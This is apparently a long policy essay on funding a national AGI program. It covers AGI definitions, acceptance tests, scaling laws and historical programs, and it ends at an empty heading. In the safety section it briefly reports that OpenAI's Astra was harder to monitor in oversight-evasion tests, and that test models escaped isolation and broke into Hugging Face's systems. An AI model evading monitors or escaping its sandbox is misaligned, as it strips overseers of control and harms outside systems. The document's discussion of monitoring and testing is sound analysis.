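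Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also wrote that AGI had arrived. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, cites interviews with researchers who were more doubtful. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected Astra to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said there was no definition stable enough to judge the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 test Brockman had just called saturated, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

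Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions:

| Definition | What would prove it | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human level on all cognitive tasks | No failures on any kind of task that people can typically do | Not reached, since even the best models fail some easy questions |
| Economic usefulness | Better results than people in most paid work, with little supervision | Unproven, with the best case in work done on a computer |
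| Graded levels, at "Competent" | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Plausibly reached, but without an agreed set of tasks |
| Battery of human abilities | 100% across ten abilities | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025, the newest model that Hendrycks and colleagues scored |

Walsh's prediction has held up fairly well. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the one Brockman was launching, would miss about 11 of the 544 questions even with four tries at each. Those misses rule out AGI in the strictest sense, but they matter less for the "Competent" level, which requires success on most tasks rather than all. By that standard, Brockman's claim is reasonable, and a government that set "Competent AGI" as its goal today might be paying for something it could already buy.

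### An acceptance test a funder could write

A funder can avoid much of this argument by writing the test into the contract before spending the money. Suppose Congress adopted Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties and required the following:

- **Unseen tasks.** The examiner writes 1,000 tasks, 100 for each faculty, and keeps them secret until the builder has handed over a fixed version of the system. Each task comes in four variants.
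- **A human comparison group.** A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
- **A reliability threshold.** A task counts as solved only if the system gets all four variants right. It must solve at least 90 of the 100 tasks in every faculty and do better than the median person under the same rule.
- **A cost limit.** The system may spend no more on a task than a person's time would cost at $30 an hour. For a one-minute question, that is 50 cents.
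- **An independent examiner.** Neither the builder nor the agency that pays for the program may appoint the examiner, and the builder gets a limited number of attempts.

The cost limit prevents the builder from running thousands of copies of the model on every question and picking the most common answer. The questions are kept secret so that the builder can't train the system on the answers, which is why Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of theirs.

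The threshold is hard to meet. A system that truly solves 90% of such tasks in every faculty has about a 58% chance of scoring at least 90 out of 100 in any one of them, but only about a 0.5% chance (0.58¹⁰) of doing so in all ten. A system that truly solves 95% would pass all ten about 89% of the time. Judging by the human raters in Kelly and colleagues' study, many people would fail too. The funder therefore has to decide whether it wants human-level performance, which includes human carelessness, or a more dependable system.

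A system could pass this test and still be of little use. All 1,000 tasks are short enough for volunteers to finish, so they would not show whether the system could run a materials laboratory for six months and remember what went wrong in the first. Because the test has no time limit, the system might also take an hour over a decision that a grid operator has to make in seconds. The test also would not show whether the system takes reckless risks or ignores instructions when no one is watching. Burnell and colleagues say that tests like theirs do not replace trials in the setting where people will use a system, and that a system's tendencies need separate study. A sensible contract would hold back part of the payment until the system had worked in two or three government laboratories for a year.

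Conversely, a system that could design new drugs but miscounted coffee mugs would not count as AGI, and the program would spend its last billions of dollars on fixing the counting error.

Even a flawed test is better than a vague goal. If the law's only requirement is to "achieve AGI", an agency that needs a success can hold a press conference like Brockman's, and no one can prove it wrong. An agency that wants another year's budget can point to the latest easy question that its system gets wrong. There will probably always be one, because researchers can keep writing new questions around each model's weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues recommend refreshing such tests as expectations rise. That is good practice for research, but a contract should allow only the questions to change, not the difficulty or the pass mark.

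A government could instead give up AGI as the goal, as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) urges researchers to do, and pay for particular results, such as those the Genesis Mission is pursuing. Such results are much easier to check. But specialized systems might be enough to produce them, and supporters of an AGI program want generality because no one can list in advance every problem a country will need to solve.

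### What a public program would add if companies arrive first

If a company reaches the agreed standard first, a government program whose only aim was to build AGI loses its purpose, though it could still pursue public aims that the company's success would not achieve.

**Safety evidence** is the clearest case. Fried reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than its earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Outsiders depend heavily on such disclosures. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review of new models before release is voluntary and does not amount to approval, and that Europe has no check before release. A public program could test models with full access to their inner workings and publish the results. It could also fund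 oversight research that companies in a hurry might neglect.

**Security** covers both theft of a model and what the model itself can do. OpenAI rated Astra its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The government could build more secure facilities for such tests, or use the models to find and fix weaknesses in public infrastructure before attackers find them.

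Companies that promise **public access** can also withdraw it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warned against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and said that OpenAI wants to make general AI available to as many people as possible. Yet OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations and kept Astra's strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. That was probably prudent, but a company decided who got access. The government could use public money to buy computing time for universities and set the rules for access openly.

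**National control** is harder to justify in the United States than in South Korea, where the government wanted a model that no foreign company could take away. The leading companies are already American, so control would have to mean something more, such as the right to run a copy of the model in a government data center or to stop its use in an emergency. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would judge whether a government program qualified, and the terms would be worked out case by case.

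These aims are easier to put into a contract than AGI because each can be checked. An outside team can spend six months trying to steal a model and report whether it succeeded. Examiners can hide dangerous actions among a system's normal work and count how many the monitors catch. An agency can check whether universities received their computing hours, and it can find out in an afternoon whether it can run a model without the company's help.

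## Judging whether AGI is close enough for money to speed it up

A government has to decide whether to fund an AGI program years before an acceptance test could show whether the program had delivered AGI. Levin and Maas argued in 2020 that money speeds up work on a problem only once researchers have divided it into known parts. In their example, the US government could have spent 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Scientists discovered fission only in December 1938, so in 1932 nobody knew what to build or which specialists to hire.

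By 1942 the work on the atomic bomb had been divided into specific tasks, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosive lenses, and separate teams could start on each. Levin and Maas use **surface area** to mean how far a research problem divides into parts that many teams can work on at once. A problem with little surface area needs a series of insights that each depend on the one before, and a thousand extra researchers may not bring the next insight any sooner. The **runway** is the stage at which the remaining steps are clear enough that massive funding would greatly shorten the time needed to finish. As a rough guide, such funding would cut a wait of more than ten years to three and a half, the length of the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, the length of Apollo.

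Levin and Maas considered three scenarios:

- **Approaching the runway.** Researchers still lack some basic discoveries about intelligence, and until they make them, nobody can draw up an engineering plan.
- **Already on the runway.** Existing methods are enough, and a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, only needs far more parameters, data and computing.
- **No runway.** One last discovery, which costs almost nothing to apply, suddenly turns existing computers and software into AGI. Huge sums never help much, because until then nobody knows what to spend them on.

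In 2020, Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AGI was not yet close enough for a large increase in funding to speed it up. They inferred this mainly from how well-informed people behaved. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for AGI, and none had even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets of more than $10 billion. There were no credible rumors of a secret government project. Levin and Maas accepted that everyone could be wrong, as DARPA was in 1983 when it started its Strategic Computing program too early.

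They also proposed six signals for judging the question more directly, but set no thresholds. All six look different in late 2026.

### Known sub-problems

The most demanding signal is a list of sub-problems that would produce AGI if researchers solved them all. Part of such a list now exists. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-5 pointed to weak long-term memory, and Kelly and colleagues' easy questions pointed to weak vision and inconsistent answers. But these are just the weaknesses that tests happened to find, and nobody has shown that fixing all three would produce AGI or that teams could fix them separately.

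OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, a goal related to AGI, by March 2028. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company was making strong progress toward this goal and already had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also sorted its researchers' use of AI into six phases of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. These phases are useful for automating a researcher's job, but they don't break the problem of building AGI into steps. OpenAI is partly betting that AI will find the missing steps, whereas the Manhattan Project started with most of its steps already known.

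### Scaling laws

Levin and Maas's next signal is a known relation between inputs and results, so that a government could work out what another billion dollars would buy. Scaling laws are the closest thing AI has to one. They apply best to pretraining, the first stage of a training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen, so lower is better. A simple scaling law is

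L(C) = E + A × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computing. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A and b from small runs and then use the formula to forecast large ones.

Suppose E is 1.6, b is 0.15, and a $100 million run reaches a loss of 2.0. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. If each unit of computing power costs the same at every scale, each tenfold increase in spending cuts the gap between the loss and E by 29%, since 10⁻⁰·¹⁵ is about 0.71.

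| Cost of the run | Loss | Improvement over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.00 | – |
| $1 billion | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| $10 billion | 1.80 | 0.08 |
| $100 billion | 1.74 | 0.06 |

The last step costs an extra $90 billion and improves the loss half as much as the first step, which costs an extra $900 million. A funder would like the predictable return, but each dollar spent on the last step improves the loss only 1/200 as much as a dollar spent on the first.

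Better methods change the constants, so the same money buys more capability. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, and most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, a fifth of what Grok 4 used in 2025.

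A bigger problem for a funder is that loss does not measure AGI. No one has a formula for the loss a model needs before it can run a laboratory for six months. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A government budgeting by loss alone would not have expected this gain, much of which came from reinforcement learning.

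### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organization METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict that the decline would slow.

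The ratio is weaker evidence for a runway than it looks, because it depends heavily on how little happened before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing capacity it had not been able to use. If so, the steep part of the curve is OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten again.

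The measurement may also be wrong. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small. Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from a Swedish news site, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output to work through a problem.

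The data do show that more work on pretraining still improves models. That was in doubt after early 2025, when many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how they took it as support for headlines that scaling was dead. But the data cover less than a year of results from one company, which is too little for a government to plan a budget around.

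### Capital, parallel work and feedback

Money buys chips more reliably than it buys discoveries, so Levin and Maas count **dependence on capital** as a sign of a runway. AI research now depends on capital heavily, because researchers need computing to find better methods as well as to train the final model. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how the inputs combine:

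progress ∝ labor⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Labor here includes work by AI. Doubling the computing alone would speed up progress by a factor of 2⁰·⁴⁵, or about 1.37, doubling the labor alone by about 1.46, and doubling both by 2. A program that bought a giant cluster without finding people, or AI systems, to use it would therefore waste much of its money. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, but the point holds for any formula in which each input needs the other.

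AI research also has **parallel approaches** that separate teams could pursue at the same time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared two of them, better data and better training recipes, at a small scale. They trained models on different combinations of publicly known recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements hardly depended on each other, so separate teams could work on each, and together they would make training about 44 times as efficient. A third team could work on reinforcement learning.

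Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifty-millionth of what Grok 4 used, and Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also suggest that good data may run out, since nobody is producing another internet's worth of it. Companies already train on AI-written text, but it is unclear how far this can replace human text. If it can't, data would be a bottleneck that money could do little about.

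**Fast feedback** depends on the kind of work. A computer can check a program or a formal proof in minutes, and a model can practice on millions of them. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Models that reason at length before answering were improving two to three times as fast as others. But those three measures mostly covered mathematics and programming. There was no acceleration on the fourth, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without other tools.

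Feedback on new training methods is slower than it looks. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small runs and help substantially only in large ones. A small experiment can therefore lead researchers to reject a good idea. The only sure test is a large run, and outsiders estimate that the largest take three to four months. The need for large runs makes the field more dependent on capital, which favors a big program, but it also limits how many times such a program could correct its mistakes in a few years.

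### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2020 Levin and Maas could assume that human researchers would make the discoveries. That assumption now looks doubtful. This affects all of the signals above, because money can buy almost any amount of AI labor.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the September report of the same title, reports how well the company's agents did the work its researchers gave them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running finished models. OpenAI called humans "still central" to the work.

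The increase from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, and it would understate any improvement if they started assigning harder tasks. The September data suggest that people still guided the agents a lot. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

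People will probably keep their advantage over agents longest in planning. METR (2026) found in July that agents beat people when the budget for a task was small and lost when it was large, so extra money still helped people more than agents. Such tests also don't measure the ability to choose a problem, which is a large part of research judgment.

The most direct evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. After 11 weeks of reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how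 one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

Two critics think the 80% is too high. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments, and that this extra computing deserves over half of the credit. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that has continued into 2026, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's models had a similar speedup when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024, before agents were strong enough to explain it. Anthropic may simply have had the same gain a year later.

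What a government could gain by spending depends on which explanation is right. If Tadepalli is right, chips for experiments would speed up the work. If METR is right, the advantage goes to whoever has the best models, and the government does not have them. If nostalgebraist is right, the gain came from one new method and may not happen again. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers full automation of AI research closer than before, but still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later.

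### The behavior of companies and governments

Companies now behave as if AGI were close enough for money to speed it up, judging by the evidence that Levin and Maas relied on most in 2020. No laboratory could raise a few billion dollars then, but companies now spend far more than that, and OpenAI's president thinks that they have reached AGI. Their warnings also fit this pattern, since people rarely ask for a slowdown in a field that is stuck. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

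But sales of AI products could also explain the spending, and that explanation barely existed in 2020. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Investors could reasonably pay for data centers because of that growth even if they thought AGI was decades away, so spending is weaker evidence that AGI is close than it would have been in 2020.

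Levin and Maas expected states to race for AGI once they could see a "runway", meaning that AGI was close enough for money to speed it up. No public program in the United States, China or Europe commits money to AGI on the scale of a crash program, so governments are not acting as if they see one. Officials may know less than the companies do, or they may think that the companies will build AGI anyway.

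### The case that AGI is still out of reach

Many researchers doubt that current methods can lead to AGI, however much money is spent on them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About a year later, The Decoder reported that a growing number of researchers saw language models as a dead end and wanted new architectures.

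The survey is the best single piece of evidence that ideas are missing, but it is dated. Reasoning models were only a few months old when people answered it, and it is unclear whether they counted reinforcement learning on such models as a current approach. Someone who did not could have answered "unlikely" and still expected the leading companies to build AGI soon. Most respondents were academics, who tend to see less of the companies' unpublished work but have less reason to exaggerate. Models have also recently produced proofs in mathematics, so a missing idea no longer has to come from a person. It is still an open question whether models can do the same in a field where no computer can check the answer.

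Weak reliability is a more practical objection. In a study listed in METR's *Notes* in March 2026, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed automatic tests. Those agents are now out of date, but the finding shows how automatic scores can overstate useful work, and the scaling laws and most of the acceleration data rest on such scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a funder would have less accurate measurements to rely on as AGI gets closer.

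Finally, a single discovery that needs little computing could matter more than scale, and AGI could then arrive without warning. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 resembles this a little, since a new kind of training greatly improved what a model could do without better pretraining. But that training used reinforcement learning, which also needs a lot of computing. The world now has far more chips than in 2020, so a discovery that needed little computing could be run on much more hardware. A government that expected such a discovery would do better to give thousands of small grants to people with unusual ideas than to build a computing cluster.

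Dependence on capital, parallel approaches and the behavior of companies suggest that the field is on a runway. Fast feedback does too, but only for work that a computer can check. The field still lacks a full list of sub-problems and a known relation between money and AGI. These matter most, because Levin and Maas treat the list as a precondition for spending vast sums well. The field is much closer to a runway than it was in 2020 and may already be on one for AI that does mathematics, programming and parts of AI research. The evidence is not strong enough to tell whether it is on one for AGI in the strict sense.

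### Readiness and the need for public money

Even clear proof of a runway would not show that the government should pay. Levin and Maas assumed that a sprint would cost more than private companies could afford, and put a Manhattan-size effort at about $80 billion a year. American companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on AI construction in 2026, about nine times as much. A runway also attracts private money, because investors are easier to persuade when the remaining steps are clearer.

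Public money should be judged by how much sooner AGI would arrive than with private money alone. Suppose that AGI is five years away at the current rate of spending, and that $80 billion a year would expand labor and computing equally. The rate of progress would then rise in proportion to total spending, according to the formula Tadepalli uses. Adding $80 billion to the $700 billion in private construction would speed up progress by 11% and save about six months. But much of that construction serves customers. If only a quarter of it, $175 billion, supports research, the same $80 billion would speed up progress by 46% and save about a year and a half.

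Both estimates favor a government program, because they assume that it would find new chips, electricity and researchers instead of taking them from companies. But they leave out what a single program might gain by getting rival laboratories to share their methods. Each company now has to rediscover much of what the others know, and arranging for them to share would cost less than $80 billion a year.

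Security problems can also hold the companies back, even when they have enough money. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it found early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and moved work on the model to more secure facilities. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing fell by a further 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, so total use hardly changed. OpenAI had enough chips for its best model but too few places to run it safely, and a larger cluster would not have helped unless it was also more secure.

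## What earlier national programs achieved and why some failed

Levin and Maas based the idea of a runway on earlier government programs, and most arguments about a national AGI program appeal to the same history. The Manhattan Project comes up most often. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) calls comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. Fewer people remember the two 1980s programs that tried to build intelligent machines, or the 2010s program that tried to simulate the human brain. The costs in the table are not adjusted for inflation.

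| Program | Goal | Science at the start | Total cost | Peak share of GDP | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | Fission known, no chain reaction yet | $2.2 billion | 0.4% | US Army | Bombs in 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | A Moon landing and safe return | Rockets could reach orbit | $19.4–25.8 billion | 0.4% | NASA | Six landings, the first in 1969 |
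| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | The sequence of human DNA | Sequencing worked but was slow and costly | About $3 billion | Under 0.01% | National Institutes of Health and Energy Department, with foreign partners | Finished two years early, with gaps |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | Covid-19 vaccines by January 2021 | Good vaccine designs for related viruses | About $18 billion in 2020 | About 0.1% | US health and defense departments | Two vaccines in December 2020, fewer doses than planned |
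| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machines that see, understand speech and reason | Rule-based programs worked in narrow fields | About $1 billion | About 0.003% | DARPA | Useful parts, no general machine intelligence |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers that reason and converse | Logic programs worked on a small scale | About 54 billion yen ($400 million) | About 0.002% of Japan's | Japan's trade ministry | Fast parallel computers that could not converse |
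| Human Brain Project, 2013–23 | A simulation of the human brain | Most of the brain's wiring unknown | €607 million | Under 0.001% of the EU's | A university consortium, for the European Commission | Brain atlases and research tools |

The three programs that fell short all concerned intelligence. None received even a hundredth of the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project did at its peak, but low funding can't be the whole explanation, because the genome project was also small and it succeeded.

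### The cost of the bomb and the Moon landings

The Manhattan Project, one of the two largest programs, cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009). Its planners had expected to spend about $148 million through 1944, and the final cost was nearly 15 times that estimate before adjusting for inflation. Few members of Congress were in a position to object. According to Leslie Groves, the general in charge, congressional leaders knew nothing about the project when they gave the War Department more or less a "blank check" in February 1944.

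Stine puts Apollo's cost at $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. A decade later, Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, added up NASA's budget documents year by year and got $25.8 billion. About $20.6 billion of that paid for spacecraft, rockets and other direct work, and the rest for launch sites, staff and the tracking network. Dreier's total is better because the data series behind the lower figure lists no money for the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although it first flew in 1961.

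Sources also disagree about Apollo's peak share of GDP. Stine gives 0.4%, the same as for the Manhattan Project, while Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* gives about 0.8%. The higher figure is for all of NASA, which also paid for weather satellites and planetary probes. US GDP in 1966 was roughly $800 billion. Apollo received $3.0 billion that year according to Stine and $3.3 billion according to Dreier, both about 0.4% of GDP. NASA's whole budget was $5.9 billion, a little over 0.7%, which rounds to 0.8% with a slightly lower estimate of GDP.

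For a program with one goal, 0.4% of the economy is the right comparison. Including the Gemini flights and robotic Moon probes that prepared for Apollo raises Dreier's total by only 9%. The choice between 0.4% and 0.8% matters because "Apollo-scale" can mean either, and Epoch AI converts these shares of today's economy to $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

Adjusting for inflation makes an even bigger difference. Dreier's $25.8 billion becomes $264 billion in 2019 dollars using an index of aerospace costs, or $641 billion as the same share of the 2019 economy.

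### The genome and the vaccines

The Human Genome Project had an easily measured goal, which was to determine the order of about 3 billion chemical letters. Laboratories could already read DNA in 1990, but it cost dollars per letter. The project therefore spent its early years mapping the genome and developing cheaper methods, and left most of the sequencing until the end. Levin and Maas put its spending at the equivalent of $400 million a year, about what CERN spent each year to build its largest collider.

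Scientists on the Human Genome Project decided in advance that "finished" would mean sequencing nearly all of the gene-containing DNA at 99.99% accuracy, leaving out repetitive stretches that no method could read at the time. This let them declare success in 2003 with about 8% of the genome missing. Another group filled the gaps in 2022.

Operation Warp Speed faced more uncertainty because nobody knew which vaccines would work. The government backed six candidates that used three different technologies, and it paid companies to start manufacturing before the trials had ended. Taxpayers risked paying for doses of a vaccine that failed, but patients would get a successful one months sooner. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had shown which protein a vaccine should target and how to keep it in the right shape.

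The program met its most important goal but missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Manufacturers had released about 64 million by the end of that month. Pfizer, whose vaccine received the first US authorization, had developed it without the program's research money, though the company did have a government order for 100 million doses.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing program

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed developing computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason. It gave the example of a radar used in a recent war. Four aircraft came over the horizon together and then fanned out, and the radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was simple, but programmers needed several days to write it, test it at home and fly it to the front. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such a tactic in the field.

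DARPA chose three applications, one for each military service: a driverless land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a carrier group's battles. These applications were supposed to "pull" the research along. A driverless vehicle, for example, needs machine vision, which needs faster computers, which need better chips. DARPA planned work at all of these levels at once, with matching timetables. It also set measurable targets, including one, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, to understand speech in real time with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words in a noisy place.

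DARPA bet mainly on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from interviews with human experts. One rule might be that if a ship's radar has failed and another ship with the same radar is nearby, the commander should consider swapping them. DARPA also bet on parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors. It planned to spend $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and about $600 million over five years. By 1993 it had spent more than $1 billion, according to War on the Rocks.

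The land vehicle was the most visible result. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes its first public test, in May 1985, when it followed about a kilometer of road at walking pace. Within two years it could reach about 20 kilometers an hour on a road, but its vision system still had trouble with shadows and changing light. The yearly demonstrations left engineers less time to improve that system, because they had to get the vehicle around a particular track by a particular date. DARPA dropped the project by the end of the decade.

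The Navy received expert systems that helped its Pacific headquarters with planning, such as finding replacements for ships that were out of action. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but never became standard equipment in fighters. DARPA also paid two companies to build a general-purpose expert system that all three applications could use, but neither delivered one. Rules were brittle because each new situation needed new ones, and large sets of rules were hard to keep consistent.

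In November 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's main computing office. He doubted that AI was the next big advance and cut its funding. Money from the Strategic Computing program moved increasingly toward high-performance computing, and by 1993 the program no longer existed separately.

Some of the work had lasting influence. Parallel computing became standard in supercomputers, and AI models now train on many thousands of chips in parallel. Speech researchers adopted shared datasets and tests, which helped statistical methods overtake handwritten rules. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which DARPA had funded for the vehicle project, trained a small neural network to steer a van, first on simulated road images in 1989 and soon afterwards on examples of a person driving. That approach is much closer to today's AI than expert systems are, although it was a minor part of the program.

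DARPA had correctly identified computing power as a limit on AI, but the shortage was far greater than it thought. The best-known computer that the program supported, the Connection Machine, could perform on the order of 10¹⁰ operations per second in the late 1980s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken it

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 1.6 billion years. With 100,000 of these machines it would still have taken 16,000 years. Even a budget as large as the Manhattan Project's could not have bought today's AI in the 1980s. It might have paid for better speech recognition or driving, which need much less computing.

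Changes in leadership probably did some damage as well. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) lists seven people who ran DARPA during the program, one of them as acting director, whereas Groves ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942 until its end. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before the work was finished. Roland writes that even veterans of the program disagreed about its goals and achievements. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

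Bowen is harsher in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, contrasting the program's spending on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because the web runs on the internet, whose basic protocols Robert Kahn helped design with DARPA's money before he conceived Strategic Computing.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

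DARPA was partly reacting to Japan, whose trade ministry had started its Fifth Generation computer program in 1982. The four earlier generations were computers built on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The ministry set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, with researchers on loan from Japanese computer makers. Early plans described machines that could converse with people, understand pictures, and translate between languages with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy.

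ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. From the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Mika's father, and a rule defining grandmothers, it can conclude that Aiko is Mika's grandmother. Many such deductions can run at the same time, so ICOT designed parallel computers for them. It aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion deductions per second, when existing machines managed tens of thousands.

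The engineers came close to the speed target. By 1992 they had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a programming language. One of their programs also helped settle some open mathematical questions about Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column.

But faster deduction did not produce the abilities the planners had described. To understand an ordinary sentence, a computer needs an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, and ICOT had no practical way to turn all of it into facts and rules. As the program went on, its leaders said less about conversation and translation and more often described the goal as parallel computing for logic, which they had achieved.

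The special hardware also lost its advantage because American companies sold ordinary workstations to a large market and improved them every year. These workstations soon ran logic programs well enough for most users. In 1992 the ministry offered ICOT's software to anyone for free, but few people could use it without ICOT's machines. The government extended the work for two years, partly to make the software run on standard computers. The project's main lasting results were research on parallel programming languages and automated reasoning, and a generation of trained researchers.

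Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation program did more to increase AI funding in other countries than the program did to advance AI in Japan. In response, Britain started its Alvey program, American companies formed a research consortium, and DARPA got its billion dollars. Japan never gained the lead in intelligent computers that other countries had feared. Kuiken argues that the United States should assume China could surprise it. In 1983, the same argument about Japan would have supported a race toward a technical dead end.

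### The Human Brain Project

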